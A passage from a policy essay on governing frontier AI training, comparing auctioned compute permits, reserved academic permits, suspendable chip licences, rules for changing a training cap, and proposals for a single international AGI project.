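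Finished models create the same kind of pressure. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* warns that developers who have built a system at great cost will feel enormous pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to leak or steal it. It calls building systems first and judging their safety afterwards "a dangerous road". This favours requiring approval before training as well as before the auction.

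The main argument for taking bids first is that reviewers are scarce. If 200 developers applied for ten permits and half of them were safe enough, checking everyone would take 200 reviews, while starting with the highest bidder and stopping once ten had passed would take about 20. Officials could do this safely if they collected no money until a developer had passed and kept the bids secret from the reviewers.

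### Reserving permits for small and academic developers

Large companies will usually outbid newcomers and universities in an auction, even those that are safe. Sastry and colleagues write that the gap in compute between universities and industry is one reason many AI professors have gone to work in industry, at least part-time. The United States and Britain have set up national AI research resources to narrow that gap. A cap on training could widen it again unless the government sets aside some permits for newcomers and universities.

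A permit is little use without chips, and Belfield expects frontier runs to cost more than any academic group or start-up can raise. A university that received a tradable permit would probably sell it, and lab A would offer up to $9.5 billion. Permits reserved for these groups should therefore be non-transferable and come with access to public computers.

Some of these computers are large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and Jupiter did nothing else, it could complete such a run in about four months. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each.

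Reserving a whole permit gives up a lot of value when there are only two. If a university replaced D, its run would have to be worth at least $1 billion on balance to match the result without the reservation. Reserving smaller permits gives up less. If the cap allowed ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, setting aside 5% of the compute would give academics five runs of 10^25 each. That would be enough to study how large models fail, though not always the newest ones.

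Applicants for reserved permits should meet the same safety standard as other applicants, especially because a university may have weaker security than a large company. As with reserved spectrum, officials would need to check that no large lab was using a small one as a front.

### Permits that the government can suspend

Approval before training relies on a forecast, so the government also needs a way to stop a run that goes wrong. Chip-level licences could provide one if they expired after a set time, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests. The authority could then revoke a licence by not renewing it.

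Suppose a developer trains a model of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, which takes about 29 days. If the licence lasts a week, the regulator has four chances to stop the run. If a test on day 10 reveals a problem, training could continue until day 14, when the run would be about half finished. A daily licence would stop it within a day, but a fault in the licensing system could then halt every run in the country. Regulators should also practise halting runs, and Miotti suggests regular drills that measure how long this takes.

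A lab that has paid $7 billion for a permit will sue if the government suspends it, so the law should state the grounds for suspension in advance. America's sulphur programme offers a model. The law that created its permits said that they were not property and that the government could limit or cancel them. The government could also hold the auction money in a separate account until the training run ends. If it suspended the permit, it would return the money if new evidence had made the whole method look unsafe, and keep it if the lab had broken the rules. The treasury would then have less reason to oppose a suspension.

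### Who may change the cap

The power to change a cap matters as much as the cap's starting level. *How to not build AGI* proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the compute behind any model, "adjustable as appropriate". The treasury and permit holders would both have a financial interest in such adjustments. In the plain auction, the treasury would collect $14 billion from two permits but $16.5 billion from three. Labs that already held permits would oppose new ones because these would lower the value of their own. The body that sets the cap should therefore neither receive the revenue nor answer to permit holders.

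*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how countries that had agreed on a compute limit might later relax it. None of the earlier treaties it surveyed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly set rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

Any condition for relaxing the limit has to be hard to manipulate. If countries agreed to raise it after a period without AI accidents, someone who opposed the change could stage an accident. A lack of accidents with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Countries could let a council of experts decide, but the council might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments bound by its decisions. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's readiness the most accurate test,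 but nobody yet knows how best to measure that progress.

Finke would therefore postpone the question. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

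This plan has a weakness if an extension needs everyone's consent, because a country that wants the limit to end could refuse. The expiring chip rules discussed by Aarne and Petrie have the opposite effect. The chips lock if governments fail to agree, so deadlock favours the most cautious country instead of the least cautious.

Five years is also a long time to leave a limit unchanged. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same number of FLOP will achieve after five years what would have taken 243 times as many at the start. Someone must therefore be able to lower the limit sooner. A regulator could be allowed to lower it alone, while raising it would require a supermajority. One-year permits would help, because a lower cap could apply to the next batch without anyone losing a permit they had already bought.

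### A single joint project

A government or group of governments could also end the contest for permits by allowing only one project to do large training runs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the institution that Miotti's plan for the AI Safety Summit is based on. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Member countries would have cloud providers enforce a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP elsewhere, and would lower that limit as algorithms improved.

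The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and if it failed it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would work in an isolated, highly secure facility and share the benefits among its members.

With only one project, no lab can win by being the most optimistic, buy a permit from a safer lab or trade votes with a rival. The project can also move slowly because no competitor is about to overtake it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, but is not sure it is the right overall plan. Belfield would start more gradually, with a pilot project run by the United States, its allies and companies. The pilot would later absorb the remaining projects.

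Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that the gain from a single project would be so large. Governments could reduce racing between companies by regulating them, and teams inside a single project might still compete. If the project included only Western countries, China might respond by combining its own laboratories and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from spies, but it would be a much more attractive target. A consortium that included China would avoid part of this problem, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether that is politically feasible.

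The greater objection is that a centralised project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the skill and the motive to expose one another's failures, and they sell their best models to stay ahead. A monopoly could keep its most capable models to itself, and with few outside experts, its leaders could more easily give a model secret loyalties. A government could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but Forethought argues that leaders could abandon those more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. It tentatively concludes that centralising Western development would do more harm than good.

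The loss of rival judges also affects safety. If lab A's leaders ran the only project, they would believe their 12% risk was 1%, and no outsider would have a comparable model to prove them wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on expert interviews, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the current arrangement does.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder. Such a network could restore some of the missing scrutiny if a laboratory needed approval from several of the others for each large run. The laboratories would have less reason to block one another than companies do, because they would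 share the proceeds.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more favourable, but it considers a different arrangement, a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

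Starting a training run is not among the examples of major decisions. If it counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could approve every run alone. On major decisions, the founding members' votes would be a more reliable check than the two-thirds requirement. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23% and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to about 68%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement. The United States would still need the support of five of the other eight founding members. Each founding member's leaders would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If one country could use them alone, it would have a veto over training regardless of the voting rules.

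A joint monopoly also may not reduce training. The same proposal would fund runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project could get well ahead and slow down later. Hausenloy and colleagues would wait for proof of safety before each advance. A government that wants fewer or smaller runs would need to write a cap into the project's founding treaty.

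Some proposals would keep several AI developers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan to reserve only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, for the joint project and let companies develop the rest. This would keep more experts working outside the project, if anyone can reliably separate the dangerous capabilities from the others. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders while they all advance slowly. Outsiders could then check one another's work, but the US–China agreement would have to hold for much longer.

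Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized countries to build a joint project that competes with American and Chinese companies. The project would spread power more widely and add another group assessing the risk, but under a cap on training runs it would also be one more applicant for a permit.

A government can correct a badly designed auction or panel before the next round of permits, but it may not be able to take back power from a single project that succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved fast enough after the first project built AGI, that project could determine what happened next for the whole world. The project might share its models or hand control to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. From the start, while they are still stronger than the project, the founding countries would therefore need to hold the means of stopping it.
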